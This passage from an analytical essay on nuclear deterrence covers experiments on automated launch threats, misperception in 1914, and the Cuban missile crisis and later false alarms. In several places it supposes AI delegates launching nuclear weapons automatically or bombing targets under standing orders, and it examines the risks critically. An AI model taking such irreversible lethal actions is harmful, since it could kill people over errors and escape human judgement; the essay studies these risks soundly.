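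Perimeter dealt with the possibility that nobody with authority would survive, but retaliation still depended on an official's willingness to fire. A leader who trusted such a system would have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning, since retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and the leader died. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi consider systems like this psychologically redundant, because people expect revenge anyway.

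Schwartz and Horowitz tested a fully automatic threat made by an aggressor in three survey experiments. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin was threatening to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin would make the final decision, while in the other an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the orders.

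In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 participants from the British public each read one version. In the third, in October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, first experiment | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | no significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
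| Willingness to cross the line | strong opposition was 20%, against 10.9% | support was about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | over 13 points higher | no significant change |

The second experiment, with about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024, dropped the sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

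The MPs became more cautious even though they did not think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer during a crisis. The MPs may also have found it easier to justify to voters a decision to back down, because an automated launch system is unprecedented.

Making the threat explicit mattered more than automating it. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the study, also includes results for a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent after an explicit threat under Putin's control, and 39.1 percent after an automated one. In the first public experiment, 35 percent thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared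 with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Explicit threats also made the public more willing to increase military spending, which would hurt Russia in the longer run.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects of automation meaningful but modest. They also acknowledge that, although they told participants in their experiments that the system was switched on, a real government would struggle to prove this to a rival. It is unlikely to show the rival its source code, in case the rival finds a weakness, and it has a reason to bluff. Its public statements might convince the rival, or the rival's own spies might confirm the claim.

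The comparison was also between a machine and Putin, whom participants could imagine as angry, proud or bluffing. It does not show how they would react to an unemotional AI delegate that judged each case on its merits. Such a delegate would have the calculating victim's problem, because a rival could expect it to calculate that retaliating would bring no benefit. The automatic launcher avoids that problem because it follows a rule whether or not retaliation makes sense. Whether an unemotional AI system would retaliate therefore depends on whether its designers bind it to a rule or let it decide case by case.

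### Mistakes and promises

A commitment that nobody can revoke can also be carried out by mistake. Early-warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening, and an automatic launcher would act on such a report unless its designers had included a way to stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz add that an enemy might hack the system, and that machine learning makes errors harder to foresee because its decisions are opaque and there is hardly any real data on nuclear war to train it on.

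More certainty may add nothing to deterrence. In the first example, A holds back once it sees a 9 percent chance of retaliation. If A already thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B's leaders would retaliate, a machine that makes retaliation certain prevents no additional attacks and adds the danger of a launch by mistake. If that danger were 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one such launch over 30 years would be about 14 percent. The machine is more useful to a state whose rival believes that a first strike would kill everyone able to order a reply, which was the Soviet concern. Even there, Schwartz and Horowitz prefer forces better able to survive a first strike, because such forces reduce the temptation to automate.

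The risk of a malfunction can help a coercer because it leaves one more thing to chance, and a target that fears a malfunction may give way sooner. But the same risk extends to the coercer's own cities, and it lasts as long as the system is on, even when there is no crisis to win.

A threat to retaliate protects a state only if the rival also believes it will be left alone if it doesn't attack. Calm can make that assurance more believable. A rival that doesn't expect outbursts has less reason to strike first out of fear, and McManus's explanation for why madness backfires implies that a steady government should be more readily believed when it offers such assurances. Calm can help limited retaliation in the same way, because such retaliation can end a conflict only if the other side trusts that the punishment will end if it stops attacking.

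Calm decision-makers still face the commitment problem, though. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to release his victim but cannot trust the victim's promise not to go to the police. Frank argues that guilt can hold people to their word just as anger can hold them to a threat. A purely calculating AI delegate would feel neither, and would keep a promise only as long as doing so served its goals. Its government could instruct it to keep its word anyway, but a rival would have as much trouble verifying that instruction as verifying an automatic launch order, and the government could change the instruction overnight.

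## Misperception in July 1914

The outbreak of war in 1914 is the standard example of leaders misjudging one another. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. Less than six weeks later Austria-Hungary and its ally Germany were at war with Serbia and the three Entente powers, Russia, France and Britain. Scholars still disagree about whether errors of judgement caused the war or only accompanied it.

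### How leaders misread each other

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) is the classic account of the errors leaders make about other states. His earlier article, *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), lists many of them. The most basic error is fitting new information to existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous and the belief is firm. He cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with the wrong colours, such as a red spade, than normal ones.

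Fitting evidence to existing beliefs can be rational, since an astronomer who revised his theories after every odd reading would make no progress. It can also lead to errors. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, assumed he had made a mistake, and missed the chance to discover Neptune. Jervis argues that even Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted the evidence to his beliefs just as Chamberlain did. A reasoner without emotions would also need prior beliefs and have to dismiss some evidence.

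Leaders overestimate other states' hostility partly because some officials consider it their job to be suspicious, and partly because people who mean no harm find it hard to believe that anyone fears them. Jervis adds that correcting this bias may not be worthwhile, because trusting an enemy by mistake can do more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

Leaders also see other governments as more united and better coordinated than they are, because they see the policy but not the quarrels and accidents that produced it. In the late 1880s, German and American agents in Samoa behaved provocatively, and each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders. Leaders also overrate their own influence when another state does what they want, but when it does something unwelcome, they blame its motives and overlook the possibility that it is reacting to them.

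Jervis is more doubtful about wishful thinking. In the 1960s American officials wanted to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but they read ambiguous signs as evidence that it would keep fighting, because that was what they expected. Expectations seemed to matter more than desires. In his 1988 article Jervis describes a narrower kind of wishful thinking, in which leaders who despair of diplomacy and expect to grow weaker exaggerate their chance of winning a war now, because otherwise their problem would have no solution. This describes Germany in 1914 better than general optimism does.

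### When firmness deters and when it provokes

In what Jervis calls the World War I model, or spiral, each side's firmness makes the other more afraid. In his World War II model, the danger is an aggressor who doubts that others will fight, so firmness can prevent war.

Neither model quite fits the war it is named after. Jervis thinks that Hitler would have fought even if he had judged his opponents correctly, and that the great powers' views of each other's intentions before 1914 may have been broadly accurate. Growing hostility does not prove a spiral. Japan and the United States exchanged increasingly serious threats before Pearl Harbor, but these mostly revealed an existing conflict over China.

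Leaders often cannot tell which situation they are in, so Jervis recommends policies that would not fail disastrously in either. These policies would combine a visible willingness to fight with credible reassurance, though he admits that nobody has fully worked out how to do this.

### A war confined to Serbia

On 5 and 6 July Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised Austria-Hungary their support against Serbia, which Vienna blamed for the assassination. Historians call this the "blank cheque" because it came without conditions. The Germans wanted Austria to strike fast, present Europe with an accomplished fact and then be friendly to the Entente. Austria instead waited until 23 July to send Serbia an ultimatum. Serbia accepted most of its terms, but Austria declared war on 28 July.

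German and Austrian leaders hoped that Russia would stay out, as it had in 1909 when it gave way over Austria's annexation of Bosnia. But Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, saw the Serbian and Bulgarian armies as a barrier protecting Russia. He warned the tsar that if Serbia fell, Bulgaria would be next and Germany would reach the Black Sea. Two of Jervis's mechanisms apply here, since German and Austrian leaders expected Russia to follow an old pattern and assumed that others also saw their aims as limited.

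Germany's leaders also knew they might be wrong. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) quotes Bethmann's view on 8 July that the assassination offered either a war Germany could win or a crisis that might split the Entente. An unbiased chancellor would probably have rated the chance of Russian intervention higher. If he shared Bethmann's aims, he might still have backed Austria, but he would have had more reason to set conditions. Van Evera points out that because Germany and Austria acted by surprise, the Entente had no chance to warn Germany before Austria attacked.

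Error played a smaller part in Austria's decision. Its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, called the war a sheer gamble, and its foreign minister expected to face Serbia in much worse conditions within two or three years. An unbiased leader who had Germany's promise of support and shared their determination to crush Serbia would probably have attacked too.

### Russia's mobilisation

Russia began secret preparations on 25 and 26 July and announced a partial mobilisation against Austria alone for 29 July, as a warning to Vienna. The generals then told Sazonov, the foreign minister, that they had no plan for a partial mobilisation and that improvising one would disrupt any later general mobilisation. Russia ordered general mobilisation at six in the evening on 30 July.

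Russian leaders believed that Germany and Austria could mobilise in secret, and that even a short delay could be disastrous. They had some reason to fear secret mobilisation, because Austria had mobilised in Galicia in 1912 without Russian intelligence noticing. They also thought they could hide their own mobilisation, but the German ambassador astonished the Russian foreign ministry by arriving with one of the red mobilisation posters that had gone up in the streets. Berlin had reliable confirmation within about 18 hours of the order. Van Evera estimates that the most any state could gain by mobilising first was two to four days.

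The Germans misread Russia in turn. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) describes how the tsar approved a list of forces to mobilise and added the Baltic fleet in his own hand, and no minister pointed out that this would threaten Germany. The Kaiser saw the Russian ships in the Baltic as a serious danger and recalled Japan's surprise attack on Port Arthur in 1904. He seems to have thought the threat was deliberate, though it was partly an oversight.

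The German army's plan made misperception far more dangerous. It required troops to seize the Belgian railway junction at Liège as soon as mobilisation began, before Belgium could prepare its defences. The army kept this secret from the German chancellor, Bethmann, and possibly from the Kaiser, so leaders in St Petersburg could hardly have worked it out, even with better reasoning.

An unbiased Russian leader who understood how little a head start was worth could have waited a day or two. It is less clear whether waiting would have prevented war. On 30 July Bethmann was urging Vienna to accept mediation, so time might have helped, but the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, was telling Vienna to mobilise against Russia at once. Van Evera thinks Germany apparently decided to attack once it learned of Russia's partial mobilisation. If so, Russia's generals were right to expect a German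 attack, and waiting would have changed little.

### British neutrality

Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) includes false beliefs about third states among the misperceptions most directly relevant to war. Germany's hope that Britain would stay neutral is an example. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, had said in February that Germany had not built its fleet in vain, meaning that Britain would think twice before helping France.

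Britain did fight, but its cabinet was divided over whether to do so until the first days of August, when the threat to Belgium did much to unite it. So the Germans were not simply misreading a settled intention. An unbiased observer in early July would also have been unsure, although Germany's plan to attack through Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed, was a strong reason to expect British intervention.

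Britain and Germany each overestimated the other's control over its allies. On 29 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned that if British interests required intervention, it would have to come at once. The Kaiser wrote that a net had suddenly been thrown over Germany's head. He believed that a serious word from London to Paris and St Petersburg would calm the crisis immediately. Grey thought mediation could begin as soon as Germany would "press the button". But Grey later wrote that he could offer the Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, only pious hopes, and appeals from the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not stop Austria.

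Van Evera thinks German leaders preferred a war against France and Russia to peace, but narrowly preferred peace to a war against Britain as well. Suppose they valued the smaller war at 1, peace at 0 and the larger war at −3. If p is the chance of British neutrality, provoking a war is worth

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 75 percent. On these numbers, a chancellor who put the chance at 80 percent would risk war and one who put it at 50 percent would not, so misjudging Britain would have been decisive.

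Jervis doubts this and thinks the Germans would probably have gone to war even if they had known they would face the whole Entente. Bethmann's sudden interest in mediation after Grey's warning supports Van Evera. Germany's decision to go ahead a few days later seems to support Jervis, but by then Russia had mobilised, and German leaders no longer thought peace was available on the old terms.

The deterrence and spiral models support opposite policies here. A clear British warning in early July might have restrained Germany, but Grey had to worry that a firm promise to France and Russia would embolden them, and the cabinet would not have authorised one. On 1 August the Kaiser tried to send the whole army east and leave France alone, but Moltke told him this was impossible. Germany declared war on Russia that day and on France two days later. On 4 August German troops entered Belgium, and Britain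 declared war on Germany.

### A short war and the cult of the offensive

All the participants expected a short war. Van Evera attributes this to a "cult of the offensive", a belief throughout Europe that attackers had the advantage. The French general Ferdinand Foch used arithmetic to argue that faster-firing guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and if everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. His calculation ignores that the defenders can shoot from trenches while the attackers cross open ground.

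Van Evera argues that this belief magnified the other dangers of the crisis. A few days' head start in mobilising matters only if an army can use it to conquer something, and the same is true of long-term changes in strength. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent, and German leaders wanted to fight before it finished, an example of the commitment problem behind preventive war. If they had understood how strong defenders were, Van Evera argues, they would have had less reason to fear a larger Russian army. They could also have stayed on the defensive in the west and fought a limited war in the east, which might have kept the war out of western Europe.

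There are two main objections. Jervis thinks that Germany's fear of decline depended only partly on its faith in the offensive, and that correcting that faith might not have changed the outcome of the crisis. FPRI's *The Outbreak of the First World War*, a summary of a book on Austrian and German strategy, says that the two governments chose offensives to achieve political ambitions. A government that wants to crush a neighbour has little use for a defensive plan, even if it understands how much machine guns favour defenders.

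It is also unclear how confident the leaders were. Jervis finds the evidence contradictory. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wrote that the German government had been convinced from the start that it could not win, but he wrote this after Germany lost the war, when he had reason to blame its civilian leaders.

Even so, correcting the belief in a short war would most likely have done more to prevent a general war than correcting any other belief of 1914. Jervis judges that leaders might well have held back if they had known they faced four years of fighting, and that the three emperors would have preferred concessions. But foreseeing such a long war required more than freedom from bias. An unbiased officer could have learned from the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War that modern firepower was terrible for attackers, although Japan had beaten Russia by attacking. None of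 those wars could have taught him that this one would last until 1918.

### Measuring hostility in the documents

In the 1960s a group at Stanford University tried to measure how perceptions changed during the crisis. *Violencia y hostilidad*, the Spanish version of a 1964 paper by Holsti, Brody and North, describes the method. The researchers collected documents written between 27 June and 4 August and signed by the British, French, Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian leaders who could commit their states' resources. From these they extracted more than 5,000 perceptions, of which 986 concerned hostility between the two coalitions. They rated the intensity of each on a scale from 1 to 9, rated how violent each side's actions were, and divided the crisis into 12 periods with equal amounts of documentation.

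| Dates in 1914 | Hostility, Germany and Austria | Violence of their actions | Hostility, Entente | Violence of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–20 July | 3.79 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.62 |
| 21–25 July | 4.13 | 5.38 | 4.25 | 4.28 |
| 28 July | 4.83 | 6.06 | 5.61 | 4.68 |
| 31 July | 5.80 | 6.30 | 5.58 | 5.50 |
| 1–2 August | 6.89 | 5.58 | 5.70 | 5.90 |
| 3–4 August | 6.42 | 6.08 | 6.10 | 6.03 |

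Across both coalitions and all 12 periods, the correlation between hostility and violent action was 0.64. Friendship, satisfaction and the desire to change the status quo had much weaker correlations with violence, and frustration was in between at 0.42. The group's earlier work had found that hostility rose before any army mobilised, so leaders at first reacted more to words and diplomatic moves than to troops.

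The correlation is weaker evidence of a spiral than it seems, because any two things that rise during a crisis will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Comparing the changes from each period to the next largely removes this shared trend, and in the published averages those changes are slightly negatively correlated (about −0.26). For example, hostility in German and Austrian documents rose most between 31 July and 1–2 August, when the violence of the two countries' actions fell.

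Another of the group's studies, by Dina Zinnes, also supports only half of the spiral. States expressed hostility towards those they saw as hostile, but a state's expressions of hostility were negatively correlated with its target's perception of hostility. Holsti and colleagues suggest that the research design may explain this.

Jervis objected in 1968 that the Stanford figures could not provide useful evidence on misperception, because a hostility score of 6 does not show whether the other side was that hostile. Winter's *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (2003) comes closer to measuring distortion by examining how British and German newspapers and diplomats reported statements from each side. Their reports played up the language of power in the other side's statements and played it down in their own side's, and the gap widened as the crisis went on.

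### Blunder or calculated risk

In *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) and later work, the historian Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders had knowingly risked a general war to dominate Europe. He rejected the idea that Europe had stumbled into war. He gave great weight to a meeting in December 1912 at which Moltke called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better". Other historians, such as Konrad Jarausch, see a calculated risk in which Bethmann hoped for a diplomatic victory or a limited war and accepted the danger of a larger one.

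Herwig (2011), in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, extends this reading to every capital, arguing that small groups of men made their decisions deliberately, for reasons of power politics, and knew the hazards. Levy concludes from his study of the crisis that the leaders' interests, alliances and domestic problems had already made war likely when the archduke died, and that the leaders had only a little room for manoeuvre.

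Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility more widely than Fischer does, giving more weight to Serbian, Russian and French decisions. Clark describes governments in which monarchs, ministers, generals and ambassadors competed to make policy, so that outsiders could hardly tell who was in charge. On this account misperception mattered a great deal, but much of it arose because governments found one another hard to read, and better reasoning alone would not have changed that.

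The argument for unemotional decision-makers is weak if Fischer is right, and only somewhat stronger if Jarausch is. The Kaiser was probably the most excitable of the leaders, and he twice tried to draw back. On 28 July, after reading Serbia's reply, he wrote that every reason for war had gone, and on 1 August he tried to avoid attacking France. Moltke's case for war rested on a reasonable forecast of Russian and French military growth, but he overestimated what a quick offensive could achieve, as did both calm and excitable officers all over Europe.

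### What one case can show

In *The Outbreak of the First World War*, Levy and Vasquez quote the historian Paul Kennedy's remark that the war offers enough data to support any hypothesis a strategist brings to it. The record is huge but has important gaps. Many crucial conversations left no written trace, and nobody has found the minutes of the French and Russian leaders' meetings in St Petersburg in late July.

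The tsar's note about the Baltic fleet and the Kaiser's reaction to Russian ships illustrate how an oversight can look like a plan, but a single case cannot show how often such errors lead to war. Scholars chose to study 1914 because it ended in catastrophe. Many of the same governments had been through the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913 with the same alliances and faith in the offensive. Those crises did not become a general war, so faith in the offensive was not enough to cause one.

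## Fear, empathy and luck in the Cuban missile crisis and later false alarms

In October 1962 American and Soviet leaders misjudged each other about as badly as the leaders of 1914 had, but they avoided war. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba that could carry nuclear warheads to the United States. President John F. Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October and imposed a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Historians still disagree about how much fear, good judgement and luck each contributed to this outcome.

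### What each side got wrong

On 19 September American intelligence agencies had concluded that Khrushchev was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because doing so would break with Soviet practice. *Mind-Sets and Missiles*, a history based partly on its author's memories of the crisis, warns against interpreting intelligence through fixed assumptions like this one. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later defended it by arguing that the blunder was Khrushchev's. The analysts had calmly worked out what a sensible Soviet leader would do, and an AI system reasoning from the same history could easily have made the same forecast.

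Khrushchev wrongly thought that Kennedy would accept the missiles once they were in place. He had bullied Kennedy at their summit in Vienna, and Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* adds that he hoped palm trees would hide the missiles. Kennedy had warned plainly in early September against sending offensive weapons, as he recalled in his *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*. But Khrushchev had approved the deployment months earlier, so the warning mostly constrained Kennedy himself. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* quotes Kennedy telling his advisers on 16 October that he should have said the United States didn't care, but that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks.

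The most dangerous errors were about what was already on the island. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled that the CIA had reported about 10,000 Soviet troops. *James Blight on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an essay by the psychologist, puts the number at about 43,000. The CIA also believed no nuclear warheads had arrived. Later research puts the number of warheads at roughly 160, including about 100 for battlefield weapons that could have destroyed an invasion force on the beaches.

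American planners expected an invasion of Cuba to involve 120,000 troops and cause 18,000 American casualties in the first ten days, including 4,000 deaths. Blight notes that this estimate left out Soviet combat troops and nuclear weapons. He thinks local Soviet commanders would probably have fired their battlefield nuclear weapons. His judgment is less certain than the planning figures, because Moscow had forbidden commanders to use these weapons without its permission, and the National Security Archive cautions that early research on the Soviet side relied on largely uncorroborated memories.

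Anyone who relied on the official figures would have far underestimated the harm an invasion could do. If dread made Kennedy treat an invasion as worse than those figures implied, it brought his judgment closer to the truth, although he did not know about the weapons that made an invasion so dangerous.

### The U-2 that Kennedy did not avenge

On 23 October Kennedy approved a plan in case Cuban defences attacked a U-2. The JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962) record that if there were clear signs of hostile action, his advisers were expected to recommend immediate retaliation against the missile site most likely to be responsible. Kennedy kept the decision for himself, and McNamara could make it only if the president was unavailable and the evidence was very clear. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of meeting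 of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*, eight aircraft were ready to destroy such a site within two hours.

On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The tapes published in *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) show Kennedy leaning at first towards an unannounced reprisal. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded him of the plan he had approved, as History News Network recounts. Kennedy asked for confirmation that the Cubans said they had shot the plane down, then put off the decision. By evening he wanted to wait through Sunday. If there was more firing and no satisfactory answer from Moscow, he was inclined to destroy all the anti-aircraft missile sites on Monday, a much bigger attack than the one he had postponed.

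The Soviet officers who fired the missile acted against standing orders, and Blight attributes their decision to the influence of the Cubans around them. Kennedy's advisers, however, assumed that Moscow had ordered the shot. One of them, U. Alexis Johnson, reasoned that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might fire on its own but that a Russian missile crew would not. Jervis described the same error in Samoa, where each government thought its rival was better coordinated than it was.

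An AI delegate instructed to carry out the plan of 23 October would probably have bombed the site that Saturday, killing Soviet soldiers over an act that Moscow had not ordered. A delegate instructed to avoid war if possible might have waited, as Kennedy did. It is hard to tell from the tapes whether fear restrained him. McGeorge Bundy, the adviser who transcribed them, heard no one raise their voice in anger. Kennedy gave practical reasons: fighter escorts could not protect low-flying planes from ground fire, and shooting back at a single gun would achieve little.

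### Seeing the crisis from the other side

In the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 24, 1962*, Khrushchev asked Kennedy to imagine receiving the ultimatum Kennedy had just issued. Kennedy replied the next day that Khrushchev still did not seem to understand why the Americans had acted. Each man asked for empathy mainly to strengthen his own case.

Khrushchev's next letter, on 26 October, was more useful. He suggested that Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, find signs of desperation and perhaps exhaustion in the letter. McNamara dismissed it as "twelve pages of fluff" because it never offered to withdraw the missiles. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, noticed that it was almost incoherent and concluded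 that the Soviets were worried. A leader trying to win more concessions would have had good reason to hide such worry, so the letter's tone was informative despite its vague terms.

In a second letter the next morning, Khrushchev demanded that the United States also remove its 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy told his advisers that "any other rational man" would think this a very fair trade, but most of them feared that America's allies would see it as a betrayal. He later pointed out that the United States could hardly justify invading Cuba if it could have got the Soviet missiles out by giving up its own in Turkey. This reasoning doesn't require fear, and it matches the bargaining models, in which a destructive war leaves a wide range of deals that both sides would prefer.

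That evening the president's brother Robert met Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. In *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), Dobrynin reports that Robert Kennedy warned him the American military wanted to return fire. Robert Kennedy offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and privately assured him that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. Khrushchev accepted the next day.

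Empathy did not always lead to restraint. Thompson, the adviser who knew Khrushchev best, believed the Soviets were beginning to give way and argued for pushing harder, such as by destroying one anti-aircraft site. He also thought Khrushchev would settle without a deal to remove the US missiles from Turkey. Nobody knows whether he was right, because Khrushchev also received a private assurance that they would be removed.

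### Blight's argument about fear

In *The Shattered Crystal Ball* (1990), Blight argues that fear of nuclear war controlled the outcome of the crisis. Political theorists had suggested that leaders would never start a war if they could see its results in a crystal ball. Blight thinks the leaders of 1962 did foresee such results and stepped back. The historian Serhii Plokhy also credits the two leaders' shared fear of nuclear war for the outcome.

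In notes on the tapes, Blight points to a moment on 27 October when McNamara told his colleagues what an attack on Cuba might lead to. McNamara said the Soviets would probably attack the missiles in Turkey, NATO would have to respond against Soviet ships or bases in the Black Sea, and that would be "damned dangerous". In the discussion afterward, John McCone, the director of the CIA, said he would trade the Turkish missiles at once. Blight infers that McNamara had frightened the group. But McNamara had also given them a forecast, which could have changed a calm listener's mind.

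Cohen (2016), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, argues that fear can make leaders more cautious. In laboratory experiments, frightened people take fewer risks if they believe they have some control over the source of the danger. Cohen argues that Khrushchev did not fear imminent nuclear war during the earlier crises over Berlin, and kept making threats. After Cuba, he stopped challenging the Western position in West Berlin and made concessions in talks on a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev said in December 1962 that it would have been insane not to be scared. According to Cohen, no amount of reading about history has the same effect. If so, an AI adviser trained on every book about the crisis would still lack the experience of fear that changed Khrushchev, and its designers would have to make it cautious in some other way.

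But Khrushchev had also learned that Kennedy would risk war over Cuba, and that alone would have made an unemotional leader more careful. Cohen replies to a related objection by pointing out that the military balance hardly changed, but Khrushchev's estimate of American resolve could change without a shift in that balance.

In another of Cohen's cases, fear increased the danger before it reduced it. In October 1969 Mao Zedong and his deputy Lin Biao feared that a plane carrying Soviet negotiators was cover for a surprise attack, and China put its strategic missiles on their highest alert for immediate launch. Not everyone learned caution from the Cuban crisis, either. In a 2008 report for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the journalist Michael Dobbs argued that success in 1962 bred an American hubris that helped lead to the war in Vietnam.

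### Castro's letter

Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. In his *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), sent on 26 October, he wrote that an American attack was almost inevitable within 24 to 72 hours, most likely an air strike. But if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he argued, the Soviet Union must not let them strike it first with nuclear weapons and should eliminate the danger then, in self-defence, however horrifying the decision.

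The wording of Castro's letter is well established, because the translation comes from the Russian archive copy and another version, *Fidel Castro's Letter*, agrees on the main points. Its meaning is less certain, because Soviet leaders read it as a call for a pre-emptive nuclear strike, while Castro later insisted that he had meant only a response to an invasion. Khrushchev rejected a pre-emptive strike, and on 28 October he asked Castro not to give the Americans a pretext to attack.

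Castro's letter is full of indignation, but its recommendation also follows from a plausible forecast of an American attack. On 27 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended bombing Cuba by Monday and invading some days later. An AI delegate given Castro's forecast and ordered to defend the revolution whatever the consequences might have made his recommendation without feeling anything. Blight describes a growing fatalism among Cubans, who thought they had nothing to lose. This fits Cohen's claim that fear makes people careful only if they think they can influence what happens.

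### Submarine B-59

The Soviet Union had also sent four submarines towards Cuba, and the Americans did not know that each carried one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American ships and aircraft forced one of them, B-59, to surface with exhausted batteries. The evidence for what happened next is mostly later recollections, which the National Security Archive (2022) has gathered.

Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was on board. In his only known public account, given in 1997, he said that planes flew just above the conning tower, blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, with searchlights, and fired their guns. Savitsky could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said a commander in that position could have dived by instinct and then assumed that war had begun. He did not say that Savitsky had ordered a nuclear launch or that he himself had prevented one.

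The fuller story comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. He said in 2012 that Savitsky panicked, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on B-59, also described an order to prepare the torpedo, but he did not witness the exchange on the conning tower.

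Popular accounts differ again. In The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), Savitsky and the political officer agree to fire while the submarine is still submerged, and Arkhipov talks them out of it before it surfaces. It is reasonably well established that Savitsky was in shock and that Arkhipov was there, but the claim that Arkhipov's veto prevented a nuclear war is much weaker.

In Ketov's account, stress caused the error, and Arkhipov corrected it by reading the signals accurately, with help from a blocked stairway. A system following its instructions might have done better than Savitsky. According to conference material in Daily Kos' *National Security Archive* (2003), a weak source on this point, the submarine's orders allowed it to use the torpedo if an attack breached its hull, which had not happened.

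### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut. He also gave reasons for doubting the warning. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted a system the military had rushed into service, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

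A calculation shows how much depends on what he believed beforehand. Suppose the system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the chance of an American attack that night is one in 100,000, the chance that an alarm is real is only about 1 percent:

0.00001 × 0.99 / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01

If the chance of an attack is instead one in a thousand, an alarm is about as likely to be real as false. Petrov had no obvious starting estimate because tensions were high after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. A machine could have done the arithmetic, but somebody would have had to give it a sensible starting estimate and program it to allow for sensor errors. The computer Petrov overruled had followed its instructions and marked the warning as highly reliable.

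The false alarm is well established, since a retired Soviet general confirmed it in the 1990s. The evidence for Petrov's reasons comes from interviews he gave years later. His role is easy to exaggerate, because he could not launch anything. If he had reported a real attack, the report would have gone to senior officers, who might also have noticed that the radar showed nothing.

### Able Archer and Reagan

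Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response. A board of presidential advisers concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. It also concluded that officers like Perroots had acted correctly by instinct, without guidance about what was at stake.

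Others doubt that there was much danger. American intelligence judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not really expected an attack, and the historian Simon Miles reached a similar conclusion from Eastern bloc archives in 2020. Either way, obedience made the reports reaching Moscow more alarming. The KGB had ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise attack, such as lights burning late in ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said they reported such signs without believing in the threat.

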